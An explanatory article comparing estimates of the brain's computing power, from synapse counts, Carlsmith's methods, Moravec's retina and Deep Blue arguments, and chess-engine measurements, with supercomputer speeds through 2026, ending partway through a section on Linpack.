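# Estimating the hardware needed for human-level AI from supercomputers, game-playing systems and animal brains

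## How computers and brains are put on one scale

Comparing computers with brains is one of the oldest ways to estimate how much computing power human-level artificial intelligence would need. The human brain is the only thing known to do everything a human mind does, so measuring what it computes would give at least a rough idea of how large a computer would be needed. But brains have no speed rating, so forecasters have to convert brains and computers to a single unit. Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from that conversion.

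Forecasters have compared computers with brains in two ways. The first is to compare speeds. They estimate how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to match the brain (a brain estimate), then check whether any existing machine is that fast. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the classic forecasts of this sort, projecting the year in which available hardware would reach the brain's figure. The second way is to match abilities. Forecasters take a program whose skill and computing needs are known, find an animal or a person with about the same skill, and divide the program's computation by the amount of brain that does the same work. This gives a conversion factor, which they multiply by the size of the human brain to estimate the computation needed for human-level AI.

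"Human-level AI" has no agreed test. Some forecasters mean a machine that can do any mental task a person can, while others mean transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters' estimates are therefore not all for the same kind of AI.

### Operations, speeds and totals

The common unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure a machine's speed. Moravec used an older measure of speed, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. MIPS can't be converted exactly to FLOP/s, because an instruction can be any basic step of a processor, such as fetching a number from memory. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a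 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats one of Moravec's calculations as roughly one FLOP. If an instruction also counts as roughly one FLOP, a million MIPS is about 10^12 FLOP/s.

Large totals usually come in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and a petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine of that speed does in a day. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, spell out the conversion:

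10^15 FLOP/s × 24 hours × 3,600 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

In a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *trend in compute used in training for headline ai results*, OpenAI compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time. Researchers still use it, as in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026).

These totals are fairly solid for machines. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives two ways to calculate them and applies both to AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. AlexNet's developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips, each rated at 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s. If the chips ran at a third of that speed, which is OpenAI's usual assumption, the total is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the program's additions and multiplications per image and multiplying by the number of images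 processed gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed for its estimates in general to be right within a factor of two or three, and nobody can estimate the total for a brain with anything like that accuracy.

### Parameters, training and inference

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple units and multiply them along the way by adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on a very large number of examples and repeatedly adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that improves the output. Training compute is the total FLOP used in this process. Inference compute is the FLOP the finished system uses to run, and people quote it per second, per task or, for a language model, per token (a word or piece of a word).

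The compute a language model needs per token, both in training and in use, can be estimated from its number of parameters. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so Kaplan and colleagues estimate that running it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, bringing the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Training a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest size in their experiments, on 23 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 1.5 × 10^9 × 2.3 × 10^10, or about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 2.4 petaflop/s-days. Producing one token afterwards takes 3 × 10^9 FLOP.

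Figures for training compute usually cover only the final training run, according to *3 Compute and AI Alignment*, a primer on the forum LessWrong. They leave out the experiments and failed attempts that came before it.

### From synapses to FLOP/s

Estimates for the brain usually start from its wiring. A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons at connections called synapses. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending an electrical spike down its output fibre to synapses with other cells, where it can raise or lower their voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of that effect as one number, the synaptic weight. The parameters of an artificial neural network also set how strongly one unit acts on the next, which is why people compare them with synapses. The comparison is loose because a synapse also contains much chemistry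 that nobody fully understands.

The human brain has about 10^11 neurons. The usual figure is 86 billion, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty doesn't matter here, because even the low end is within a factor of two of 10^11. Synapses are harder to count, and most estimates lie between 10^14 and 10^15.

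Firing rates are even less certain. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, from AI Impacts, gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 firings per second for an average neuron, based mainly on the brain's energy supply. The energy available to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, allows an average of only about 0.16 firings per second. The cortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy. If energy use is proportional to both volume and firing rate, the average for the whole brain is 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or about 0.29 per second. Direct recordings give higher rates, from 3 to 18 per second in the visual cortex of cats and macaques. But electrodes miss quiet neurons, which may make up around 90% of the total, so AI Impacts would divide these readings by ten.

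A synapse-counting estimate multiplies these figures together and adds an allowance for what happens inside each neuron:

FLOP/s = (synapses × firings per second × FLOP per firing) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his study, gives the numbers needed for a low and a high version of the calculation.

| Quantity | Low | High |
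|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Firings per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per firing, at each synapse | 1 | 100 |
| **Synapse term, FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^17** |
| Neurons | 10^11 | 10^11 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| **Neuron term, FLOP/s** | **10^13** | **10^17** |

The low figure of 1 FLOP per firing assumes that a spike reaching a synapse only adds the synaptic weight to the next cell's voltage, which is one addition. The high figure allows for more complex effects. A published model by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar uses 40 FLOP to calculate how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith rounds this up to 100 to cover things he may have missed.

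The neuron term comes out as large as the synapse term, even though there are at least a thousand synapses to every neuron, because neurons have to be updated much more often. In this scheme, a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once in several seconds. The simulation has to check whether each neuron fires at every time-step, which may mean a thousand times a second or more. One simple operation per neuron every 10 milliseconds gives the low figure of 100 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that make a neuron fire, takes about 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or roughly a million FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thinks that is more detail than necessary.

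These estimates are very sensitive to their inputs. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations per second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Assuming one firing per second instead gives 10^14. Carlsmith found about a dozen such estimates in the literature, ranging from 10^12 to 10^17, and traced most of the spread to the choice of synapse counts and firing rates. Because the estimates all use the same method, their rough agreement is weak evidence that the method is right.

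An estimate that counts synapse updates only when spikes arrive may be too low. If each synapse needs updating every millisecond regardless, updates alone would number 10^17 to 10^18 per second. A 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues also suggests a higher number. They needed a seven-layer neural network to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. Running that network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Carlsmith gives this result little weight because a smaller network might do as well, and the brain may not depend on the timing of every spike. He also points out that a system can take a lot of computation to predict without being able to compute much itself. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane could not be used as one.

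Other considerations suggest that the method gives estimates that are too high. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a model might not need to represent each one. Counting the transistors of an ordinary computer in the same way gives a figure well above the FLOP/s that the computer can perform. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers stronger, though he grants that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than that it is necessary.

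### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's study is the most thorough attempt to weigh these arguments together. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and worked through four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce its performance. It relies mainly on counting synapses and gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The functional method takes the computing power a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method divides the brain's power supply of about 20 watts by the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit, which caps the brain at about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. The communication method tries to infer the brain's computing power from how quickly it moves information.

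The range of 10^13 to 10^17 also has to cover learning, because a brain rewires itself as it works. Carlsmith calls this a significant source of uncertainty. Several of the neuroscientists he spoke to guessed, by analogy with the backward pass in AI training, that learning would roughly double the computation needed to run a fixed network, which is a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

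The functional method is in effect a conversion factor, as one of Carlsmith's examples shows. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 10^9 FLOP per image. People recognise some ten images per second, and matching that rate takes the classifier 10^10 FLOP/s. If a version as good as human vision would need ten times more, and if sorting images occupies a tenth of the visual cortex, which would be 0.1% to 1% of the whole brain by neuron count, the estimate for the brain is 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. If human-level vision instead needs a thousand times the classifier's computation, and the task occupies only 1% of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes, the estimate rises to between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The two estimates use the same classifier and differ only in judgements about how good it is and how much of the brain does the same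 work. Carlsmith describes his own inputs here as "very made-up".

The limit method is based on physics, but its energy cap applies to erasing bits, and nothing guarantees that one erasure in the brain does the work of at most one FLOP. Several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith that the brain almost certainly falls far short of the cap, and he relies more on their reasoning about how much energy neurons waste than on the limit itself.

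Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. These are personal degrees of belief, and he warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. Hardware of roughly the right speed already existed when he wrote. The V100, a graphics chip that sold for about $10,000, reached 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached about 4 × 10^17.

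### What "enough" leaves open

Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to do the brain's tasks, and explains "enough" with an example. A builder wants to put a brick bridge over a river that already has a steel one. By working out how many bricks can replace a given amount of steel, the builder might learn that 100,000 bricks would suffice. A cleverer design might need far fewer, but the builder can't tell how few from the steel bridge. It also makes no sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains. Similarly, an estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s means that this much computing power would be enough, not that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second or that a machine needs that many. Evolution built the brain from slow cells with a limited energy supply, and engineers may find ways to do the same tasks with less computation.

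A computer with enough FLOP/s may still have too little memory or internal communication. Carlsmith's figures assume that both keep up with the arithmetic, which can be harder to achieve than the FLOP/s. Ten V100s would supply 10^15 FLOP/s, but if each synapse stores about one byte, holding 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take the on-chip memory of roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s.

The largest gap is between the computation needed to run a system and the computation needed to train it. A brain estimate in FLOP/s describes a computer that could run a mind-like program if someone already had one. Producing the program takes additional computation, often far more. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much. A machine can therefore be fast enough to run a human-level system years before anyone has enough computing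 power to train one, or knows what to train it on. Carlsmith left the question of training to his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose forecast starts from his brain estimate.

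## Deep Blue and the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the small sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He worked out how fast a computer must be to do the retina's job, then scaled the answer up to the size of the whole brain. He checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. People still use versions of the retina calculation, but the chess check has held up much less well.

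### From the retina to the brain

Moravec built robots that navigate by sight, and by 1998 researchers in his field had about thirty years' experience of what visual tasks a computer of a given speed could perform.

| Speed | What a vision program can do | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | Finely hand-crafted programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey-scale patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
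| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long trips by Navlab, a self-driving vehicle |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the surroundings coarsely in three dimensions | Several stereo-vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The last row is an extrapolation. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS machine would finish in 3.6 seconds.

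To get from here to the brain, Moravec needed a piece of nerve tissue that does something robots also do. The retina has about 100 million neurons, and its output leaves through the million fibres of the optic nerve. Each fibre carries signals about one patch of the image, marking a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Moravec counted this as a million detections per image, at about ten images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so:

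1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

That is about 10^14 FLOP/s if one instruction counts as one FLOP, or a tenth of the figure Carlsmith later thought was probably enough. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach the lower figure in the 2020s.

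Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses a second, but his estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. He found some support for the estimate in the brain's memory capacity. If each of 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is also the usual ratio in computers. But Moravec explains that computers have that ratio because it suits buyers, so the agreement may well be a coincidence.

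Moravec also used the figure of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron to compare robots with animals. A housefly has about 100,000 neurons, which makes it equivalent to 100 MIPS, the power of the computer that steered Navlab. Moravec compared the computing speeds of the robot and the fly but not their abilities, and following a road is only a small part of what a fly does. The estimate for the fly is also uncertain. His figure for the retina is 1,000 MIPS for 100 million neurons, or only 10 instructions per second per neuron, and at that rate a housefly is equivalent to 1 MIPS. The two estimates for the fly differ by a factor of 100 because Moravec scaled from the retina to the brain by volume and from the brain to the fly by number of neurons.

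### How good a sample the retina is

The choice between volume and neuron count came up as soon as the paper appeared. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a set of comments and replies in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain differ too much in structure to be compared fairly by volume. By his count of neurons, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, which would lower the estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small, but his own ratios imply that it is too large.) He also worried that the retina is unusually stereotyped and flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more. He separately calculated a figure of 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's, from the connections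 between groups of cortical neurons.

Moravec answered that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same amount of material and energy. He therefore expected evolution to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells. He granted that the retina might not be typical. Because vision is so important, evolution may have packed computation more densely into the retina than into the rest of the brain, which would make his estimate too high. But the retina also has to be thin and transparent, and evolution may have found better designs in parts of the brain without that constraint, which would make his estimate too low.

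The retina method has one advantage over counting synapses, which is that it starts from what the whole retina achieves and so already includes the contribution of any mechanism inside the cells. Moravec made this point in reply to another commenter, Paul Hughes, who had suggested that tiny tubes inside neurons might do a lot of hidden computing. The argument works only if the retina detects nothing but edges and movements, and Carlsmith lists other things that neuroscientists have found it doing. It anticipates the path of a moving object, signals when an expected flash fails to arrive, adjusts to changes in light level and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another.

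Newer models are designed to capture more of this by predicting the actual spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres form the optic nerve. A three-layer neural network published in 2019 by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues, trained on the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes, takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Most of that computation processes the input, so the amount per cell depends on how many cells share it. Carlsmith assumes 2,500, which gives about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 for a retina with a million of them. A 2017 network by Eleanor Batty and colleagues, trained on primate cells, comes to about 10^14, compared with Moravec's figure of 10^9.

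Carlsmith scaled all three figures up to the brain in several ways.

| Basis for scaling | Brain relative to retina | From Moravec's retina, per second | From the 2019 network, FLOP/s | From the 2017 network, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
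| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

Moravec's estimate for the retina therefore implies 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and the estimates based on neural networks imply 10^16 to 10^20. Even the brain-to-retina mass ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 25, because published weights for the retina range from 0.02 to 0.4 grams.

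Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence that the brain needs more compute than his synapse counts suggest. The amount the networks use depends on choices such as the size of the input image, and nobody has shown that smaller networks would do worse. He also finds it surprising that the functions Moravec left out should multiply the compute required by 10,000 or 100,000. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2, at 10^10 FLOP/s, needs half the compute the 2019 network uses for a 50-by-50-pixel patch. Part of the gap is probably because Moravec estimated the compute needed to detect edges and movement, while the networks have to reproduce the firing of particular cells, which may include much that an artificial eye could do without.

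### Chess as a check

Deep Blue seemed to offer a way to test the estimate without relying on the retina. It played chess about as well as the best human, and its speed was known. Moravec rated its chess chips as equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Chess is an unnatural task for a brain, but he thought Kasparov, probably the best player ever, might plausibly apply 1/30 of his brain's power to it. He concluded that Deep Blue's near-equality with Kasparov supported the estimate.

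The trouble is where the 1/30 comes from. The check needs three quantities:

brain estimate = speed of the equally good machine ÷ share of the brain's power that goes into chess

Moravec calculated the share by dividing his figure for the machine by his figure for the brain, and had no separate measurement of it. If the retina calculation had given a billion MIPS for the brain, the share would have been about 1/300, and if it had given 10 million, about 1/3. Either would have sounded just as reasonable for a chess champion. Only an estimate below 3 million MIPS would have been a problem, because Kasparov would then have needed more than his whole brain. The low end of Sandberg's neuron-count estimate, 1 million MIPS, is below that, but one could still answer that Deep Blue wasted most of its computation.

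Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a page drawn from his book of the same year, adds that the 1/30 is plausible for Kasparov "but hardly anyone else". That leaves even more room to adjust the share. An amateur's brain is about the same size as Kasparov's, yet a far slower machine can match the amateur at chess, so each level of skill needs its own fraction. The retina estimate doesn't need the Deep Blue check, and Moravec (1998) makes the same calculation in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* without mentioning Deep Blue.

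### What 3 million MIPS measures

Deep Blue combined an IBM computer of 30 processors with 480 custom-built chips that could only analyse chess positions. Moravec put its general-purpose power at 1,000 MIPS, 3,000 times less than the 3 million MIPS he used in the check.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, describes in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) how they shared the work with ordinary software. Deep Blue chose a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions they led to. In a search twelve moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, the software handled the first eight moves and the chips handled the last four. Because the possibilities multiply at every move, the software dealt with under 1% of the positions. A chip needed about ten clock cycles per position, while a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000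 instructions to do the same work.

Deep Blue sustained about 200 million positions per second. At 40,000 instructions per position, that is equivalent to 8 million MIPS, and its theoretical peak of a billion positions per second would be equivalent to 40 million. Slides about the chip from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, give a range with a low end equivalent to 10,000 instructions per position, or 2 million MIPS sustained. Moravec's figure is between 2 and 8 million MIPS, but Deep Blue's computing power as a share of Kasparov's brain now ranges from 1/50 to 1/12, or 2/5 at peak speed.

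All of these figures estimate the computing power needed to imitate Deep Blue on an ordinary computer, which is more than an ordinary computer would need to play chess equally well. Hsu points out that a method too slow for software can work well on a chip, where many circuits operate at once. A programmer without the chips would have picked methods that need less computation.

The same gap is far wider in people. Moravec put the human ability to do general-purpose calculation, one deliberate step after another, at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. At that rate, someone working through Deep Blue's 40,000 instructions by hand would need more than eleven hours for a single position. Kasparov could compete only because his brain, like the chips, was doing something it was good at. This is a fair reason for Moravec to have used the larger figure, but it means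 the comparison covers only what Kasparov and Deep Blue were each specialized to do, not the general ability of either.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the published exchange, guessed that reprogrammable circuits could give a high-end desktop computer Deep Blue's power on any task for less than $6,000. The hardware for human-level AI therefore already existed, he thought, and only the programming was missing. Moravec had reason to doubt such shortcuts. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. Communication between them was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation.

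### The same chess on less hardware

If Deep Blue needed 3 million MIPS only because of the way it played, a better program should need less. In 2020 a forum user called hippke measured how much less in *Measuring hardware overhang*, using 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish 8, a leading conventional chess program, and opponents that included slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. hippke slowed the copies by limiting how many positions they could search, then used old benchmarks to convert the limits into MIPS. On the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, Stockfish stayed above 2850, roughly Kasparov's level in 1997, until its speed fell to 68 MIPS. That is slightly slower than a 486 processor sold for desktop computers in 1994, which ran at 70 MIPS.

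hippke thought the figure accurate to within 50%, but the conversion to MIPS turned out to be the weak part. A 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, relies on direct counts of positions instead and moves the date at which a home computer could have matched Kasparov to 1997. In those counts, Stockfish rates 2802 when it searches 68,000 positions per move and 2977 when it searches 137,000. Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion, some 300,000 to 600,000 times as many. The 1997 date may even be too cautious. At the three minutes per move of the Deep Blue match, 137,000 positions is about 760 per second, and the follow-up quotes a benchmark of 1,000 per second for a chip from 1989.

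Other details of the comparison favor Stockfish. The ratings come from games between programs, so nobody knows exactly how a slowed-down Stockfish would have done against Kasparov, who was good at finding a computer's weaknesses. In comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke also acknowledges giving the program a gigabyte of memory, almost unheard of on a 486. These details could change the result by some factor, but it would have to be a factor of tens of thousands for the original figure to be right. More recent evidence is thinner but points the same way. In *The future of computer chess*, a thread on a chess programmers' forum, one contributor reports that a later Stockfish easily beats a 2005 program on the same hardware with a thousandth of the thinking time.

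Moravec's check can now be repeated with his own figure of 1/30. The table uses 100 MIPS for the 1997 home computer because Moravec put personal computers of that year at just over 100 MIPS.

| Machine at about Kasparov's level | MIPS | Brain estimate if chess uses 1/30 | Share of a 100-million-MIPS brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue at its peak, from Hsu | 40 million | 1.2 billion MIPS | 1/2.5 |
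| Deep Blue sustained, from Hsu | 8 million | 240 million MIPS | 1/12 |
| Deep Blue, from Moravec | 3 million | 90 million MIPS | 1/33 |
| Stockfish 8 on a 1997 home computer | 100 | 3,000 MIPS | 1/1,000,000 |
| Stockfish 8, 2020 measurement | 68 | 2,000 MIPS | 1/1,500,000 |

With 68 MIPS in place of 3 million, the implied brain estimate falls almost 50,000-fold, to about 2,000 MIPS, which by Moravec's reckoning is the power of two retinas. Human brains didn't change between 1997 and 2020, so the check measured the state of chess programming. It never tested the original estimate, because nothing in the method rules out that Kasparov used only about a millionth of his brain's power on chess.

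The 68 MIPS figure covers only running the finished program. It excludes the computation Stockfish's developers use to test each change, which involves playing thousands of fast games on modern machines. Moravec's figure for Deep Blue also excludes development, so the comparison between the two is fair.

### Whether speed was what AI lacked

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same match. In *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a book review in *Science* written a month after Kasparov's defeat, he argued that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player does, and took this as a measure of how poorly researchers understood intelligence. McCarthy gave no calculation, but dividing Moravec's 3 million MIPS by a few million gives about 1 MIPS for Kasparov's chess. He did describe the human methods that the programs lacked.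 People consider only promising moves, apply what they learned about a bad move to similar positions, and analyse regions of the board separately before considering how they interact. He suggested that on a board four times as wide, people would play almost as well as before, while a program like Deep Blue could no longer search deeply. He wanted tournaments with strict limits on computation, so that progress would have to come from ideas.

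McCarthy was closer to the truth about chess. He predicted that champion-level play was possible with far less computation than Deep Blue used, and Stockfish's 68 MIPS is much nearer to his 1 MIPS than to Moravec's 3 million. His broader claim is much harder to support. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough for intelligence "if only we knew how to program them". By Moravec's figures, a medium-sized computer of 1980 did about a million calculations per second, 100 million times fewer than he estimated for the brain. Chess has fixed rules and a small board, so a large reduction in computation for chess is weak evidence that a similar reduction is possible for vision or everyday reasoning.

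Moravec thought McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He believed that most human skill is unconscious and takes enormous computation. He blamed this attitude, along with a lack of money, for AI's slow progress. In *Power and Presence* he says the computers available to a typical AI project stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because researchers moved to cheaper machines as fast as computing improved. Once computing power began to rise, programs started to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country.

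The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether this history supported Moravec's argument. Many AI researchers had avoided the fields in which progress had kept pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, because those fields seemed to need fast computers. They had instead chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason to expect faster machines to help there. He also asked whether Moravec would favour firing most AI researchers and spending the money on supercomputers for the rest, since Moravec's argument seemed to imply that this would speed up progress.

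Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in such an extreme case, but held that computing power was the limiting factor under current conditions. In a small model he then built, 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and each have a 100-MIPS computer that costs the same, and the price of computing halves every year. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes a millionfold improvement, or about twenty halvings, so AI arrives in year 20. Firing half the researchers doubles the power of each remaining machine and gains one year. Keeping only ten, with supercomputers, brings the date forward to year 14, provided those ten can make all the necessary discoveries. Moravec thought they couldn't, because building AI takes a lot of trial and error and much of it depends on luck.

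Hanson replied that this was only the start of a model. It still needed the number of trials AI would take, the cost of each, and how the success rate depends on both people and machines. He added that if large teams carried no penalty, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers when the hardware became cheap enough.

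## The fastest supercomputers against the brain

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, 100 million MIPS or about 10^14 FLOP/s, gave forecasters a target, and they usually measure progress towards it with the TOP500 list. A group of computer scientists has published this ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers every June and November since 1993. They rank the machines by their speed on Linpack, a test in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations. Forecasters can divide a machine's Linpack score by a brain estimate to get the number of brains it equals, and extend the trend in top scores to find the year when the fastest machine should equal one.

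### Forecasts from the 1990s

Moravec wrote in 1998 that the largest supercomputers were within a factor of 100 of the power needed to mimic a human mind, and that their successors a decade later would have more than enough. The top machine at the time, ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, scored 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 1/75 of his brain estimate. He expected computers costing around $1,000 to reach the estimate in the 2020s.

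The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a range for the brain's computing power in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). His low end was Moravec's 10^14 operations per second. For the high end he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the result from 2.5 × 10^17 to 10^17. He expected hardware to reach the low end between 2004 and 2008 and the high end between 2015 and 2024 if computing power kept growing at its usual rate.

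Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected supercomputers to match that by 2009 and $1,000 computers by 2019.

| Linpack score, FLOP/s | First top-ranked machine above it | Edition | Brain estimate at about this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | BlueGene/L, United States | June 2005 | Moravec's, and Bostrom's low end |
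| 10^15 | Roadrunner, United States | June 2008 | The amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough |
| 2 × 10^16 | Tianhe-2, China | June 2013 | Kurzweil's |
| 10^17 | Summit, United States | June 2018 | Bostrom's high end |
| 10^18 | Frontier, United States | June 2022 | Middle of the range from the retina networks |

The forecasts for supercomputers were fairly accurate. Both of Bostrom's periods contain the right year, and ten years after Moravec's prediction the top machine was ten times as fast as he thought necessary. Kurzweil's forecast was about four years too early.

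Cheap machines took longer than supercomputers to reach estimates of the brain's computing power. J. Storrs Hall, in the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, recalls predicting in 2007 that $1,000 would buy about 3 × 10^13 operations per second by around 2020, a figure he got by averaging two of Moravec's estimates, 10^13 and 10^14, on a logarithmic scale. Two years later, graphics chips already offered about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s for $500, so a hobbyist could have reached that figure for roughly $8,000. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5080, a $999 graphics card that it rates at about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s in ordinary arithmetic and twice that in the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use. Moravec's date for $1,000 machines was about right, at least if the card alone counts as the computer. Reaching Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 would take nearly 200 of these cards, even at the higher rate.

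By Moravec's estimate, BlueGene/L was fast enough to run a human mind in 2005, but nobody had the software to do it. Kurzweil had allowed about ten years between cheap brain-scale hardware and human-level AI, because he thought researchers could develop the software only once they had fast machines. According to Hall, Kurzweil consistently gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI.

### LineShine

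The top machine in November 2026 is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China. TOP500 (2026) gives its Linpack score as 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Dividing that by four brain estimates gives very different answers:

- at 10^14 FLOP/s per brain, LineShine equals about 22,000 brains
- at 10^15, about 2,200
- at 10^17, about 22
- at 10^18, about 2.

LineShine also draws 42 megawatts, enough to power about two million human brains at 20 watts each. Even by the lowest of these estimates, it does far less computation per watt than a brain.

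The spread comes entirely from the brain estimates, because the machine's score is the same in every line. The top Linpack score grew about a thousandfold between Roadrunner in 2008 and Frontier in 2022, so raising the brain estimate from 10^15 to 10^18 delayed the date when the top machine matched it by only fourteen years. Growth has since slowed. LineShine, four years after Frontier's debut, is only about twice as fast, and at that pace another factor of 1,000 would take about forty years.

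### Linpack and two other tests

The choice of test matters about as much as the choice of brain estimate. Linpack puts unusually little demand on a machine's memory and internal network. Solving n equations in n unknowns takes roughly (2/3)n^3 operations on a table of n^2 numbers, so with ten million equations the machine performs nearly seven million operations for each number in the table. The processors can stay busy while the rest of the machine slowly fetches the next batch of numbers. LineShine's Linpack score is 80% of its theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflop/s.

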